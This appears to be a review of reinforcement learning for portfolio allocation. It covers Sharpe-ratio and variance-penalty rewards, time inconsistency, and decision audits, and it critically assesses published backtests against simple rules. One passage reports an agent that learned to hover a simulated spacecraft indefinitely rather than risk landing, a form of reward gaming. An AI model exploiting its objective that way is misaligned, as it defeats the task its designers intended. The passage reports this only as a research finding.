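The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the running Sharpe ratio is S = A/√(B − A²). If η were zero, the new return would leave S unchanged. The differential Sharpe ratio, D, is the rate at which S changes as η rises from zero. By calculus, S responds to a small change in A at the rate B/(B − A²)^{3/2}, and to a small change in B at the rate −½A/(B − A²)^{3/2}. Multiplying each rate by the corresponding change gives

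D_t = [B_{t−1}(R_t − A_{t−1}) − ½A_{t−1}(R_t² − B_{t−1})] / (B_{t−1} − A_{t−1}²)^{3/2}.

If z is the number of standard deviations by which the new return exceeds the running average, the formula simplifies to D = z − ½S(z² − 1). The first term rewards a high return, and the second penalizes an unusually large move in either direction.

If an agent's returns have a running average of 0.05% a day and a standard deviation of 1%, its running Sharpe ratio S is 0.05, or 0.79 per year. If today's return is 1%, z and the reward are both 0.95. With η = 1/252, the running ratio rises by about 0.95/252, from 0.0500 to 0.0538. A gain of 3% would have given a reward of 2.76, and a loss of 3% a reward of −3.26.

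The agent gets this feedback every day instead of once at the end of the test. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2026) chose the reward for that reason and set η to about 1/252. They also optimised their mean-variance benchmark for the Sharpe ratio, because earlier comparisons had often trained the agent for one goal and optimised the benchmark for another.

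The reward still only approximates the score, which is the Sharpe ratio of the whole test and weights every day equally. Without discounting, the sum of the daily rewards multiplied by η is roughly the final running ratio minus the initial one. With η = 1/252, a return from three years earlier has about 5% of the weight of the latest one, so the sum mostly reflects the last year or two. With discounting, the agent instead maximises a weighted average of the running ratio's future values.

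The reward also depends on the averages A and B, which summarise the agent's past. In the setup of Sood and colleagues, the agent observes its holdings, 60 days of asset returns and three measures of market volatility, but not A or B. The same trade in the same observed market can therefore earn different rewards for reasons the agent cannot see. If both averages are zero at the start of a run, the formula's first value is zero divided by zero, so a program needs a minimum value for the standard deviation. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) includes such a minimum. It also subtracts a penalty from the reward when the portfolio falls further below its previous peak. This changes the goal, because a fall from a peak depends on the order of returns, which the Sharpe ratio ignores.

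The reward also starts to fall once a gain is large enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* (2021) gives the threshold as the average squared return divided by the average return, or B/A. Beyond that point, the penalty for a large move grows faster than the credit for a high return. In the daily example the threshold is a gain of 20% in one day, which a diversified portfolio will practically never reach. But the threshold lies 1/S standard deviations above the average, so it falls as the agent's record improves. An agent averaging 2% a month with a standard deviation of 4% reaches it at a monthly gain of 10%. That agent would receive a lower reward for a gain of 12% than for one of 10%, though few clients would consider the larger gain worse.

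### Training on the exact ratio

Nägele and colleagues avoid the approximation in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by rewarding the agent with the change in the exact Sharpe ratio at each step, so that the rewards add up to the final ratio. For the series 2%, 0%, 2%, 0%, the ratio is 1 after two returns, 1.41 after three and 1 again after four. The third return therefore gives a reward of 0.41 and the fourth a reward of −0.41. Nägele and colleagues compared this reward with the differential one on the sector data that Sood and colleagues had used. They expect the exact ratio to give consistently better results, but only once someone solves overfitting, in which the agent learns chance patterns in its training data that do not recur.

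*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the plain return as the reward and changes how the algorithm combines rewards. The agent's value network predicts a few statistics of the returns still to come, such as their number, sum and sum of squares, instead of one total. These statistics have their own version of the Bellman equation, because each additional return adds 1 to the count, itself to the sum and its square to the sum of squares. For the same series, in percent, the statistics calculated from the end backwards are (1, 0, 0), (2, 2, 4), (3, 2, 4) and (4, 4, 8). The last set gives an average of 4/4 = 1 and a variance of 8/4 − 1² = 1, so the Sharpe ratio is 1.

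Tang and colleagues tested the method on the same eleven US sector indexes, with five seeds for each method. Its average Sharpe ratio in the test period was 1.12 (standard deviation across seeds 0.92), compared with 0.48 (0.79) for the method of Nägele and colleagues and 0.29 (1.22) for the differential Sharpe ratio. The lead of 0.83 over the differential Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.68, so luck in the choice of seeds could explain it.

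The theory is also less complete for random markets than for predictable ones. The average of the Sharpe ratios in several possible futures generally differs from the Sharpe ratio computed from statistics averaged over those futures, and Tang and colleagues leave studying the difference fully to later work. Their method cannot exactly handle measures that need the whole list of returns at once, such as the median or the semivariance, which measures risk using only returns below the average.

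### Profit minus a variance penalty

Many mandates specify a risk aversion rather than the highest Sharpe ratio. The natural objective is then the average return minus λ times the variance of the return, where λ replaces the earlier γ/2. Rewarding each return r with r − λ(r − average)² matches this objective, but standard algorithms assume a fixed reward, and this one changes whenever training changes the policy because the average depends on the current policy.

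Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by alternating between two steps. The program measures the average reward of the current policy and calls it y. It then holds y fixed and trains the agent on the reward

r − λr² + 2λry,

which equals r − λ(r − y)² + λy². The last term is a constant, so the agent pays for its squared distance from the old average. Once the policy has improved, the program measures y again and repeats. Zhang and colleagues prove that no round lowers the mean-variance objective if the training step is exact. They also prove that the objective converges, though possibly to a policy that is only better than its close neighbours. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can carry out the training step.

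They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, such as running and hopping, with random noise added to every action. With λ = 1, it scored higher than the ordinary version of the same algorithm on six of the eight, measured by the mean of total reward minus its variance. On the hopping task, the mean fell by only 3% and the variance by 71%. On the simulated cheetah, the variance fell by 98% but the mean fell by 44%, a loss that many users would not accept. Older methods that directly penalise the variance of total reward learned almost nothing on seven of the tasks. These results do not show that the method would learn as well from market data, because a simulator can supply a million new steps, whereas ten years of daily prices contain about 2,500.

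The method also penalises the variance of each step's reward, which is easier to estimate than the variance of the total, but the two can differ greatly. Suppose two strategies each gain or lose 1% every month. One alternates between gains and losses, and the other repeats its January result all year. Their monthly variances are the same, but the first ends the year roughly where it started and the second ends it about 12% up or down, which matters to a client who cares about year-end wealth. Zhang and colleagues note that the variance of the total discounted reward cannot exceed the per-step variance divided by (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, this limit is 10,000 times the per-step variance, while independent rewards would give only about 50 times.

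### When the reward misses the mandate

A common shortcut is to penalise the squared return instead of the variance, which removes the need to know the average return. The average of the squared return is the variance plus the square of the average return, so the shortcut also penalises expected gains.

With asset A from the earlier example, which has an expected excess return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, the shortcut makes the best position 14% too small. In general, it divides the position by 1 + S², where S is the Sharpe ratio over one step. For monthly steps the position is 1.3% too small, and for daily steps the error is negligible. The error grows with the Sharpe ratio, so the agent underinvests most in the assets that offer the client the best return for their risk.

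If the agent can borrow, lend and sell short freely, the shortcut changes the size of the position but not the mix of risky assets, and a smaller penalty would correct it. If the agent must stay long-only and fully invested, it cannot shrink its position, so it changes the mix instead. Tavakoli and colleagues found that under these limits, the correction made the portfolio worse in all fourteen of their tests with 30 or 49 industries.

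Their own correction adjusts the risk penalty and the trading costs together. Suppose the mandate subtracts five times the variance from the expected return, and the best portfolio has an expected excess return of 0.8% a month. Dividing the penalty on squared returns by 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.008 = 1.08 restores the mandate's risk aversion, but the trading costs must also be divided by 1.08. Otherwise the agent treats trading as 8% more expensive than it is and trades too little. The correct divisor depends on the best portfolio, which is what the agent is trying to find. One update of Zhang and colleagues' method, starting from the current holdings, removes about 98% of the error without requiring the best portfolio to be known.

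Other rewards lead to portfolios much further from the mean-variance target. Tavakoli and colleagues adapted a published reward that penalises losses on each asset separately, so a gain on one asset does not reduce the penalty for a loss on another. The resulting portfolio was almost a hundred times further from that target than the one chosen with squared returns.

Even an accurately computed variance penalty can produce unwanted behaviour. Tang and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, with a reward equal to its usual total minus the variance. A successful landing brings a large reward and a crash brings a large penalty, both of which raise the variance, so the agent stayed in the air until the attempt ended.

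### Why the best plan changes over time

Markowitz's problem covers a single period. When a mandate concerns wealth at the end of several periods, the plan that is best at the start may no longer be best later, even if everything happens as expected.

Suppose an investor has $100 to invest over two periods. In each period the risky asset gains 30% or loses 20% with equal probability, and the investor can borrow or lend at zero interest. The mandate is to maximise expected final wealth minus 0.004 times the variance of final wealth.

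| Policy | First stake | Stake after a gain | Stake after a loss | Expected final wealth | Variance | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed at the start | $104 | $80 | $120 | $110.20 | 1,275 | 105.1 |
| Equilibrium policy | $100 | $100 | $100 | $110.00 | 1,250 | 105.0 |

The fixed plan has the highest possible score at the start. Under this plan, the investor invests more after a loss and less after a gain, which brings the expected results of the two cases closer together and reduces the variance measured from the start. After the first period, only one case is still possible, so the investor no longer gains anything from bringing them together. Recalculating at that point gives a stake of $100 in either case, and switching to it raises the score for the remaining period by 0.1.

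Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Time Consistent Behavior Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (2014) traces it to the variance of final wealth, which includes uncertainty about how the first period will turn out. That uncertainty disappears once the period is over. The Bellman equation requires the best plan for the full horizon to remain the best plan from every later point, so algorithms that rely on it do not apply directly.

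An investor can respond by committing to the original plan. *Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (2021) takes this approach and converts the problem into one with an ordinary expected reward. In the simplest continuous-time market, the solution described by Chen, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *A Bayesian oriented exploration and reinforcement learning in continuous-time mean-variance portfolio optimization*, is to hold

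amount in the risky asset = (Sharpe ratio / standard deviation) × (target − current wealth).

The target is a fixed number chosen at the start, so the position grows after losses. Huang, Jia and Zhou (2024), in *Mean–Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to learn such a plan without first estimating means and covariances. They prove that, in a standard model with constant means and covariances, the average gap between the agent's Sharpe ratio and that of an investor who knows the market shrinks towards zero as training continues. Chen and colleagues point out that a small investor sees the same market returns whatever it holds, so random trades do not help it learn the expected return any faster.

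The alternative is an equilibrium policy, in which the investor's position at every date is the best one given the choices it will make later. *A non-zero-sum game with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework* (2025) compares this to a game between the investor's present and future selves, in which none can gain by deviating alone. For a small number of periods, a program can find the equilibrium by working backwards from the end. Learning it from data is harder because the usual proof that each round of training improves the policy no longer holds. Guo, Huang and Yu, in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026), developed an algorithm for learning equilibrium policies and tried it on a market with one risky asset, where a formula gives the correct answer.

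The choice between the fixed plan and the equilibrium policy should depend on the mandate, but the phrase "maximise mean minus variance" does not distinguish between them. A client who locks money away until a fixed date and judges only the final result might prefer the fixed plan. If the client can review the mandate every year, the equilibrium policy is the more natural target, because a policy that requires larger bets after losses would be hard to defend at the first bad review.

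### Checking decisions instead of profits

Tavakoli and colleagues compare the agent's decisions with the equilibrium policy. In their audit, the agent does well if its positions are close to those the mandate implies, whether or not they make money. A backtest instead checks whether the agent earns a higher ratio than the mean-variance rule.

The main quantity is the deviation gain, which is how much the mandate's score could improve if the agent changed one position at one date and kept its later policy the same. In the two-period example, the fixed plan has a deviation gain of 0.1 after the first period, and the equilibrium has none. An auditor who knew the true market could compute this gain exactly. The certificate, the paper's main theoretical result, gives an upper limit on the gain using quantities that can be computed without knowing the equilibrium.

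This bound applies to agents with an actor that chooses positions and a critic that predicts the expected gain still to come. The square root of the deviation gain is at most the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the actor's chosen position is from the best position according to the critic. The second is half the square root of the risk penalty, multiplied by an upper limit on how much the critic's error varies between market states. For example, if the risk penalty is 1, the actor already chooses the best position according to the critic, and the critic's error varies by at most 0.02, then the deviation gain is at most (0.02/2)², or 0.0001.

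Only variation in the critic's error matters, because a critic that is too optimistic by the same amount in every state still ranks the positions correctly. An error that hides room for improvement is more dangerous. Tavakoli and colleagues built an example in which the actor had nothing left to improve according to its critic, but the true deviation gain was 0.103. A check for whether training had settled would have passed this agent. The certificate's limit of 0.897 was loose but did not rule out this gain.

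### Nine markets and twenty seeds

The controlled experiments use a simulated market with one risky asset and two visible states, one with better prospects. Returns tend to be low when the market moves into the worse state. A loss today therefore often comes with poorer prospects for later gains, which makes final wealth more variable than one would expect from a single period's figures. The equilibrium policy accounts for this by holding less of the asset. A myopic reward does not produce this adjustment because it depends only on the mean and variance of the current period's gain.

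The corrected reward uses two outcomes drawn independently from the same starting point. It equals their average gain minus a penalty for the squared difference between them, including the difference in the critic's predictions of what comes next. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws equals the variance, so the calculation does not require the mean. It does require two outcomes for the same month, which a simulator can generate, but historical data contain only one.

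Tavakoli and colleagues trained agents in nine markets, which combined three degrees of persistence in the market's states with three horizons (4, 12 and 24 periods). They used twenty seeds for each market and gave the myopic and corrected versions the same data, starting networks and number of updates. On average, the corrected reward reduced the distance from the equilibrium policy by 59.2%, from 0.610 to 0.249, and the largest deviation gain by 81.4%, from 0.0032 to 0.0006. Almost all of the improvement in distance came from including future prospects. A further change to how the critic represents its predictions barely affected the decisions but lowered the certificate's limit by 27%.

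More data did not make up for the wrong reward. In a simpler version of the experiment, increasing the samples per date and state from 128 to 8,192 reduced the corrected agent's distance from 1.44 to 0.16. The myopic agent's distance fell only from 1.50 to 0.59, because it was accurately learning a different policy.

Tavakoli and colleagues repeated the comparison with PPO, which Sood and colleagues also used. PPO is a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Across two of the markets and ten seeds, the corrected reward reduced the distance to the reference by 33.3% and the largest deviation gain by 49.8%, so the benefit does not depend on one training algorithm. But after 32,768 training steps, the corrected PPO agents were still far from the reference, at a distance of 1.15.

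### An audit without a verdict

The exact certificate requires the market's true probabilities. Tavakoli and colleagues also give a version that estimates them from fresh data, with 95% confidence. In their example, an auditor must decide whether a trained policy meets a mandate that allows a deviation gain of at most 0.001. The policy's true gain, computed from the simulator, was 0.0005, so it should have passed. After 786,432 new observations, however, the audit could show only that the gain was below 0.005, so the result was inconclusive. The same policy would have passed with a tolerance of 0.01.

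If each observation were a month, that sample would cover 65,536 years. The method also assumes independent draws from known states, whereas real market data are a single history with hidden states and months that depend on one another. The experiments do not cover trading several risky assets over many periods, the effect of the agent's trades on prices, or policies that respond to wealth. The audit is therefore usable for a small simulator, but nobody has yet shown that it works for an agent trading a realistic portfolio.

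The tests on US industry data were simpler, using direct optimisation to choose a portfolio one month at a time, with no trained agent. Across seven ways of estimating covariances and three sets of industries, the corrected reward reproduced the intended mean-variance portfolio almost exactly but did not improve realised performance. The uncorrected squared-return reward scored slightly higher on the mandate's own measure, and minimum variance scored higher than both in all 21 cases. A likely reason is that the squared-return reward penalises expected gains, which makes the portfolio rely less on estimated means, and these were poor guides to the following month. Because the corrected reward followed the mandate more closely, it was more exposed to errors in those estimates.

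## Do reinforcement-learning agents beat the rules?

In published backtests, reinforcement-learning agents often beat the minimum-variance rule but rarely beat equal weight after trading costs are deducted from both. Results against the mean-variance rule depend heavily on how researchers estimate its inputs. Few studies test the agent and the rules under the same conditions, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the set-up that produced it.

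### Conditions of a fair comparison

The agent and the rule should have the same objective and the same information. If the agent is trained to maximise profit while the rule minimises variance, a difference in their Sharpe ratios partly reflects their different objectives. Information includes the length of history as well as the kind of data. An agent trained on five years of prices uses more information than a rule based on the last three months, even if both use the same three months of prices on the day they trade.

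The agent and its benchmarks should also choose from the same assets under the same limits. In *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent and the optimised benchmarks must all keep each of seven assets between −20% and 60% of the portfolio, with absolute weights that add up to no more than 150%. Limits on cash are especially important because an agent that can sell everything during a crash has an option that a fully invested rule lacks, although holding a constant share of cash leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged.

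Every strategy should pay the same cost per trade, and the rebalancing schedule should not force any strategy to trade more than it needs to. At a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded, a strategy whose purchases and sales add up to 25 times its value in a year loses about 2.5% of that value to costs.

A trained agent's test score varies with its random seed, a problem the rules do not have. If ten equally skilled agents have test scores with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best will score about 0.46 above the average by luck alone. A fair report therefore gives the average and spread over all seeds, or selects one agent using only data from before the test. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) reports the mean of the middle half of ten seeds' scores, with a 95% interval. That interval covers luck in training but not in the market, because all ten agents faced the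 same prices.

Another option is to average the portfolio weights of several agents and score the combined portfolio, as the vine copula study does. An investor could hold that portfolio, but it is usually more diversified than any one agent's, so its score is not representative of a typical agent's.

The choice of baselines matters as much as how a study treats them. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) recommends comparing a complicated allocator with equal weight, the market portfolio, a strategy that never trades, and volatility scaling, which reduces a position when its price swings grow. Most of the studies below include only one or two of these.

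### The FinRL tests

FinRL is an open-source library for training trading agents, and its papers helped make minimum variance a standard baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known strategy in this line of work, an ensemble from 2020. The ensemble combines three agents, each trained with a different actor-critic algorithm (PPO, A2C or DDPG). Each agent's reward is the change in the portfolio's value after costs. Every quarter, the program retrains all three agents and compares their Sharpe ratios over a three-month validation period. The agent with the highest ratio then trades for the next quarter.

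The test used the 30 shares in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a US stock index, with a trading cost of 0.1%. Later FinRL papers repeated it over other periods. The table gives the Sharpe ratios.

| Strategy | January 2016 to May 2020 | July 2020 to June 2021 | July 2020 to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.30 | 2.81 | 1.53 |
| A2C | 1.12 | 2.24 | 1.37 |
| PPO | 1.10 | 2.23 | 0.99 |
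| DDPG | 0.87 | 2.05 | 0.88 |
| Minimum variance | 0.45 | 1.98 | not reported |
| Dow index | 0.47 | 2.02 | 1.32 |

The ensemble beat minimum variance by a wide margin in the earliest test, but the two strategies had different options. The agents could hold cash, and a fixed instruction made them sell everything whenever a "turbulence index" passed a threshold. This index measures how unusual the day's returns are, given past averages and covariances. The minimum-variance portfolio evidently stayed invested, since it fell 34.3% from its peak, compared with 9.7% for the ensemble. The test ended on 8 May 2020, weeks after the pandemic crash, so avoiding that crash greatly affected the score.

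The standard deviations support this explanation. The minimum-variance portfolio had an annual standard deviation of 17.8%, compared with 9.7% for the ensemble, even though the agents were trained to make a profit. The agents are unlikely to have found a much safer mix of the same thirty shares, so most of the difference probably came from time spent in cash. Applying the same instruction to the minimum-variance rule would show how much of the ensemble's lead came from learning. Yang and colleagues did not include an equal-weight or mean-variance portfolio in the comparison, or report how much the results varied across random seeds.

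Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) presented the *FinRL* library and tested it on the year from July 2020, when the Dow returned about 33%. They repeated the ensemble test and also trained agents to set portfolio weights directly. The best of these, an A2C agent, had a Sharpe ratio of 2.36, compared with 1.98 for minimum variance. It earned 42.6% against the rule's 24.1%, but took more risk, with a standard deviation of 15.5% against 11.2%. A Sharpe ratio lead of 0.38 over a single year could easily be due to luck. The paper also allows users to tune an agent's settings during the testing period, and a score from a period used for tuning overstates how well the agent will do later.

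Liu, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *FinRL-Meta*, reran the ensemble test with nine more months of data. The ensemble's lead over the Dow was 0.21, down from 0.79 in the 2021 paper, and the PPO and DDPG agents fell below the index. The extra months may not explain the whole change, because the newer library also replaced the turbulence index with the VIX, a measure of expected market volatility derived from option prices. The ensemble's largest fall from a peak was 11.4%, close to the Dow's 11.3%.

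Liu and colleagues warn that researchers can keep retraining an agent until its backtest looks good, which leaks information from the test into the agent. They also warn of survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that survived. Their rerun reports no result for the minimum-variance rule, so we can't tell whether the earlier lead over that rule continued.

### Sood and colleagues' ten yearly tests

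Sood and colleagues directly compared reinforcement learning with the highest-Sharpe version of the mean-variance rule. They used daily prices from 2006 to 2021 for the eleven sector indexes of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Both strategies began each test year with $100,000 in cash and traded every day, without short sales or borrowing.

The study shifted its training, validation and test periods forward one year each round. In the first round, five PPO agents with different seeds trained on data from 2006 to 2010, with the differential Sharpe ratio as their reward. The researchers used 2011 for validation and tested the agents on 2012. The agent with the best validation reward became the starting point for five new agents in the next round. Ten rounds produced 50 agents and covered the test years 2012 to 2021. Each agent trained for 7.5 million simulated days. Five years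 contain about 1,260 trading days, so training repeated each one roughly 6,000 times.

The mean-variance rule estimated means and covariances from the last 60 days and applied Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage to the covariances. The study averaged the agents' scores across all five seeds in each test year, then across the ten years.

| Measure | PPO agents | Mean-variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 12.1% | 6.5% |
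| Annual standard deviation | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.17 | 0.68 |
| Largest fall from a peak in any test year | 33.0% | 33.0% |

The study meets several of the conditions well. The agents and the rule have nearly the same goal, the same assets and the same limits, and the average includes every seed instead of only the best. However, the agents observed the VIX and two measures based on recent market volatility, none of which the rule received. Sood and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons for giving agents outside information such as news signals.

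The 60-day window made this inequality larger. Both the agents and the rule used it, but the agents had also learned from at least five years of training data, and each new group started from an agent trained on earlier data. The rule used only the last 60 days, which is far too little data for estimating average returns.

Leaving out trading costs probably did not help the agents against this rule, because the rule traded more than they did. In March 2020, its average daily change in holdings was nearly twice theirs. Costs would matter much more in a comparison with an equal-weight portfolio or a fund that holds the whole market, because neither needs much trading. The study does not compare the agents with either of these, or with a minimum-variance portfolio.

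The table has no row for the market, but Huang and colleagues calculated a Sharpe ratio of 0.89 for the S&P 500 from 2010 to 2020, which gives a rough comparison. The agents' score isn't directly comparable because it is an average of yearly ratios. Suppose a strategy returns 20% in a calm year with a standard deviation of 10%, then loses 20% in a turbulent year with a standard deviation of 40%. Its yearly Sharpe ratios are 2 and −0.5, which average 0.75, although its average return is zero. Dividing the average return in the table by the average standard deviation instead gives about 0.97 for the agents and 0.45 for the rule, so the averaging raised both scores but did not create the gap between them. On these figures, the agents were much closer to the market than to the rule, although the dates differ by two years.

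The agents had volatility signals and could move into cash, yet in their worst year they lost about as much from the peak as a rule with no extra information and no training. Their higher Sharpe ratio therefore came from better results in ordinary times, not from avoiding the worst loss.

Tang and colleagues trained agents with the same reward and sector indexes, but their agents averaged only 0.29. Differences in training or the test period, or luck with the seeds, can apparently change the result by more than the 0.49 gap between the agents and the rule.

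### A wider set of rules

*Reinforcement Learning and Portfolio Allocation* (Lavko, Klein and Walther, 2023) tested five algorithms against several rules. Its eleven datasets contain US and European shares, grouped by characteristics such as company size and recent price growth, and a set of eleven sector funds. The test covered 2019 and 2020, with monthly rebalancing and a trading cost of 0.1% for every strategy. The agents learned from prices alone and paid the same cost during training, which discouraged them from trading too much.

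Five agents on eleven datasets give 55 comparisons with each rule. The agents beat minimum variance in 47, tied in two and lost in six, judged by the Sharpe ratios in the paper's tables. Against equal weight, they won 22, tied one and lost 32. Most of the differences in Sharpe ratio between the agents and equal weight were small, as were the differences in the largest fall from a peak, which suggests that many of the agents had learned to hold nearly equal weights.

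The paper concludes that the agents outperformed "mean-variance" approaches, but the rule labelled MV in its tables is minimum variance. The highest-Sharpe rule did much better on the sector funds, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best agent, 0.47 for equal weight and 0.33 for minimum variance. These funds track much the same sectors as the indexes in the study by Sood and colleagues, where the highest-Sharpe rule clearly lost. The two results do not contradict each other, because the periods and estimates differ, but they show that a single win over "mean-variance" establishes little.

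Another version of mean-variance beat every agent on all eleven datasets. It uses a model of how each share responds to four factors: the market, company size, value and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep rising). The comparison favoured the rule, because the agents did not receive the factor data. Lavko and colleagues attribute the rule's advantage to this data. They also report only one score per algorithm, with no spread across seeds.

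### A specialised agent against general-purpose ones

Huang and colleagues report the most favourable result against strong baselines. Their agent learns a mean-variance plan without estimating means and covariances. They compared it with 14 other strategies on 100 random sets of ten S&P 500 shares. Every strategy rebalanced monthly and stayed fully invested in shares, and the classical rules used ten years of past data. The mean-variance rule minimised variance for an expected return of 15% a year, which was also the agent's target.

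| Strategy | 2000 to 2020 | 2000 to 2010 | 2010 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent | 0.567 | 0.381 | 0.946 |
| Equal weight | 0.496 | 0.319 | 0.780 |
| Minimum variance | 0.488 | 0.197 | 0.974 |
| PPO | 0.344 | 0.269 | 0.574 |
| DDPG | 0.297 | 0.224 | 0.516 |
| Mean-variance, 15% target | 0.290 | 0.011 | 0.713 |

The specialised agent had the highest Sharpe ratio over the full twenty years and ended with more money than equal weight in 76 of the 100 sets. The second-highest Sharpe ratio, 0.532, came from a more cautious mean-variance rule, optimised for the worst case among many markets that resemble the past data. The agent's lead came mainly from the first decade, which included two crashes. In the second decade, minimum variance was slightly ahead, and Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between the agent and the other leading strategies.

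PPO and DDPG, the algorithms behind much of the FinRL work, did far worse than equal weight and minimum variance over the full twenty years. In the first decade they beat minimum variance but still trailed equal weight. Their standard deviations over the full period were above 40% a year, about twice that of equal weight, so they appear to have concentrated their money in a few shares. The specialised agent's advantage therefore seems to come from its design rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

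The ban on cash also changed the specialised agent's strategy, which was originally to invest more after losses. The researchers scaled its positions so that they always added up to the whole portfolio, which left only the proportions between shares. In this test, the agent therefore in effect held a slowly changing mix of ten shares and rebalanced it every month.

The shares came from companies that stayed listed from 1990 to 2020. A strategy that rebalances towards fixed proportions buys more of a share after it falls, which is safer in a test where no company fails. This selection probably helped equal weight too, so it may not explain the agent's lead, but it inflates all the scores. The agent's inventors also ran the comparison, and a test by other researchers on a complete list of shares would be more convincing.

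### Recent tests with trading costs and several seeds

The master's thesis *AI-Driven Portfolio Management* (Aarnio, 2025) compared three reinforcement-learning agents with equal weight on ten large US companies. The agents were trained on data from 2010 to 2019 and tested on 2020 to 2024, with a trading cost of 0.1%. They used data that equal weight does not need, such as company accounts, interest rates and bond-market volatility. Even so, equal weight had the highest Sharpe ratio at 1.08, followed by DDPG at 0.92, A2C at 0.84 and PPO at 0.81. The differences were not statistically significant, so the test does not show that equal weight was better, but the extra information and training brought no visible gain.

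An agent can also earn more than an equal-weight portfolio and still have a lower Sharpe ratio. Song and Xiang (2026), in *When News Gets Old*, trained agents to manage ten US shares, then tested them on each year from 2023 to 2025. The agents' reward was growth in wealth, with no penalty for risk. Each week they could keep their holdings or choose from a list of portfolios, such as one with 40% in a single share and the rest spread equally across the others.

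The agents that used only market data returned 19.1% a year after costs, compared with 17.6% for equal weight, but their Sharpe ratio was lower, at 1.00 against 1.13. Adding signals from company reports did not help. With reports arriving four weeks late, the three versions that used them had Sharpe ratios between 0.96 and 0.98.

Trading costs took about 2.7% of the portfolio a year from the market-data agents and 0.1% from equal weight. Without these costs, the agents' return would have exceeded equal weight's by roughly four percentage points instead of one and a half. When Song and Xiang raised the cost from 0.1% to 0.3% for one of the versions that used reports, keeping its decisions fixed, its return fell from 18.0% to 12.3%. This overstates the effect, since an agent trained with the higher cost might have traded less, but it shows how much the ranking can depend on the assumed cost.

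### One hundred agents in Taiwan

Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, most thoroughly tested the effects of random seeds and trading. They trained 100 PPO agents with identical settings on 103 Taiwanese shares. Each agent held 15 shares at a time and paid 0.15% on every purchase or sale. They tested the agents from January 2025 to July 2026 and scored them on total return instead of the Sharpe ratio, so the results are evidence of how well the agents chose shares, but not direct evidence of how well they balanced return and risk.

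In a sharply rising market, an equal split bought on the first day and left alone returned 240%, and one rebalanced daily returned 218%. The median agent returned 190%. Only 29 of the 100 agents beat the untouched portfolio, and 36 beat the rebalanced one. Trading costs explain part of the shortfall, but even without them only 39 would have beaten the untouched portfolio.

The researchers then built 200 portfolios of 15 random shares and changed them just often enough to match the agents' trading. The portfolios' median return was 189%, almost the same as the agents'. After costs, a randomly chosen agent had a 0.51 probability of beating a randomly chosen portfolio, where 0.50 would mean no advantage. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.44 to 0.59, so the agents may have had a modest advantage that the test could not detect.

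In the market the agents traded, a rule that bought the 15 shares with the highest returns over the last 60 days earned 308% after the same costs and beat 82 of the agents. Buying the 15 least volatile shares, a simple rule related to minimum variance, returned only 67%. In a boom like this one, an agent could beat a low-risk rule by a wide margin without any skill.

Returns varied widely among the 100 agents. Two returned more than 1,000%, the better of them 2,222%, so a study that trained many agents and reported only the best could have made the method look very successful. Even five runs with the same seed differed by up to 390 percentage points, apparently because other parts of the computation also varied. Tuning did little to improve test results. A higher learning rate raised the median lead over equal weight on validation data from 6.0% to 13.3%, but the number of agents that beat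 the untouched portfolio in the test rose only from 29 to 35, an increase that chance could explain.

To investigate why the agents did poorly, Lin and colleagues also trained the same network to copy the 60-day rule, and 25 of 32 copies beat the untouched portfolio. This shows that the network could represent a profitable strategy, but not that anyone could have earned those returns, because the researchers already knew the rule had worked in the test period. When they trained a good copy further with PPO, its score on PPO's own training objective fell. The main obstacle may therefore be the training algorithm rather than the network's size or the quality of its inputs.

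### What the tests support

The evidence does not show that reinforcement learning generally beats equal weight. The general-purpose agents lost more comparisons than they won in the tests by Lavko and colleagues, and they had lower Sharpe ratios than equal weight in those by Huang and colleagues, Aarnio, and Song and Xiang. Most of the gaps are small enough that they could be luck, so the tests do not prove that equal weight is better either. But equal weight needs no training and hardly any trading, so an agent that only matches it has not justified the extra training and trading.

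Agents have a better record against minimum variance, though this may partly reflect the periods tested. Many of the tests cover years when shares rose strongly, which favours strategies that take more risk than the rule. In the test by Huang and colleagues, however, minimum variance beat both general-purpose agents in the rising second decade and over the full twenty years, but trailed them in the decade with two crashes. Only the third, specialised agent beat the rule over the full period.

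Results against mean-variance are too mixed to say whether agents generally beat it. The rule lost when it used a 60-day window and when it used ten years of data with a fixed return target, but its highest-Sharpe version beat all five agents on the sector funds. A study that reports a win over "mean-variance" therefore needs to state which version it used and how that version compares with equal weight on the same data.

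Agents won most clearly in papers where researchers presented their own method or library. In most tests that compared standard algorithms with equal weight, the agents tied or lost. This could happen without anyone acting improperly, because researchers naturally spend more effort improving their own method than the methods they compare it with, and an unsuccessful method is less likely to become a paper.

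The tests also overlap. Most use large US companies between 2010 and 2025, so ten such studies provide much less evidence than ten studies of separate markets would. None of the tests combines several markets, a complete list of past companies, realistic costs, many seeds and a full set of well-tuned rules. Adding the missing rules to an existing study would be an easy first step, since they need no training and run in seconds on the same data.

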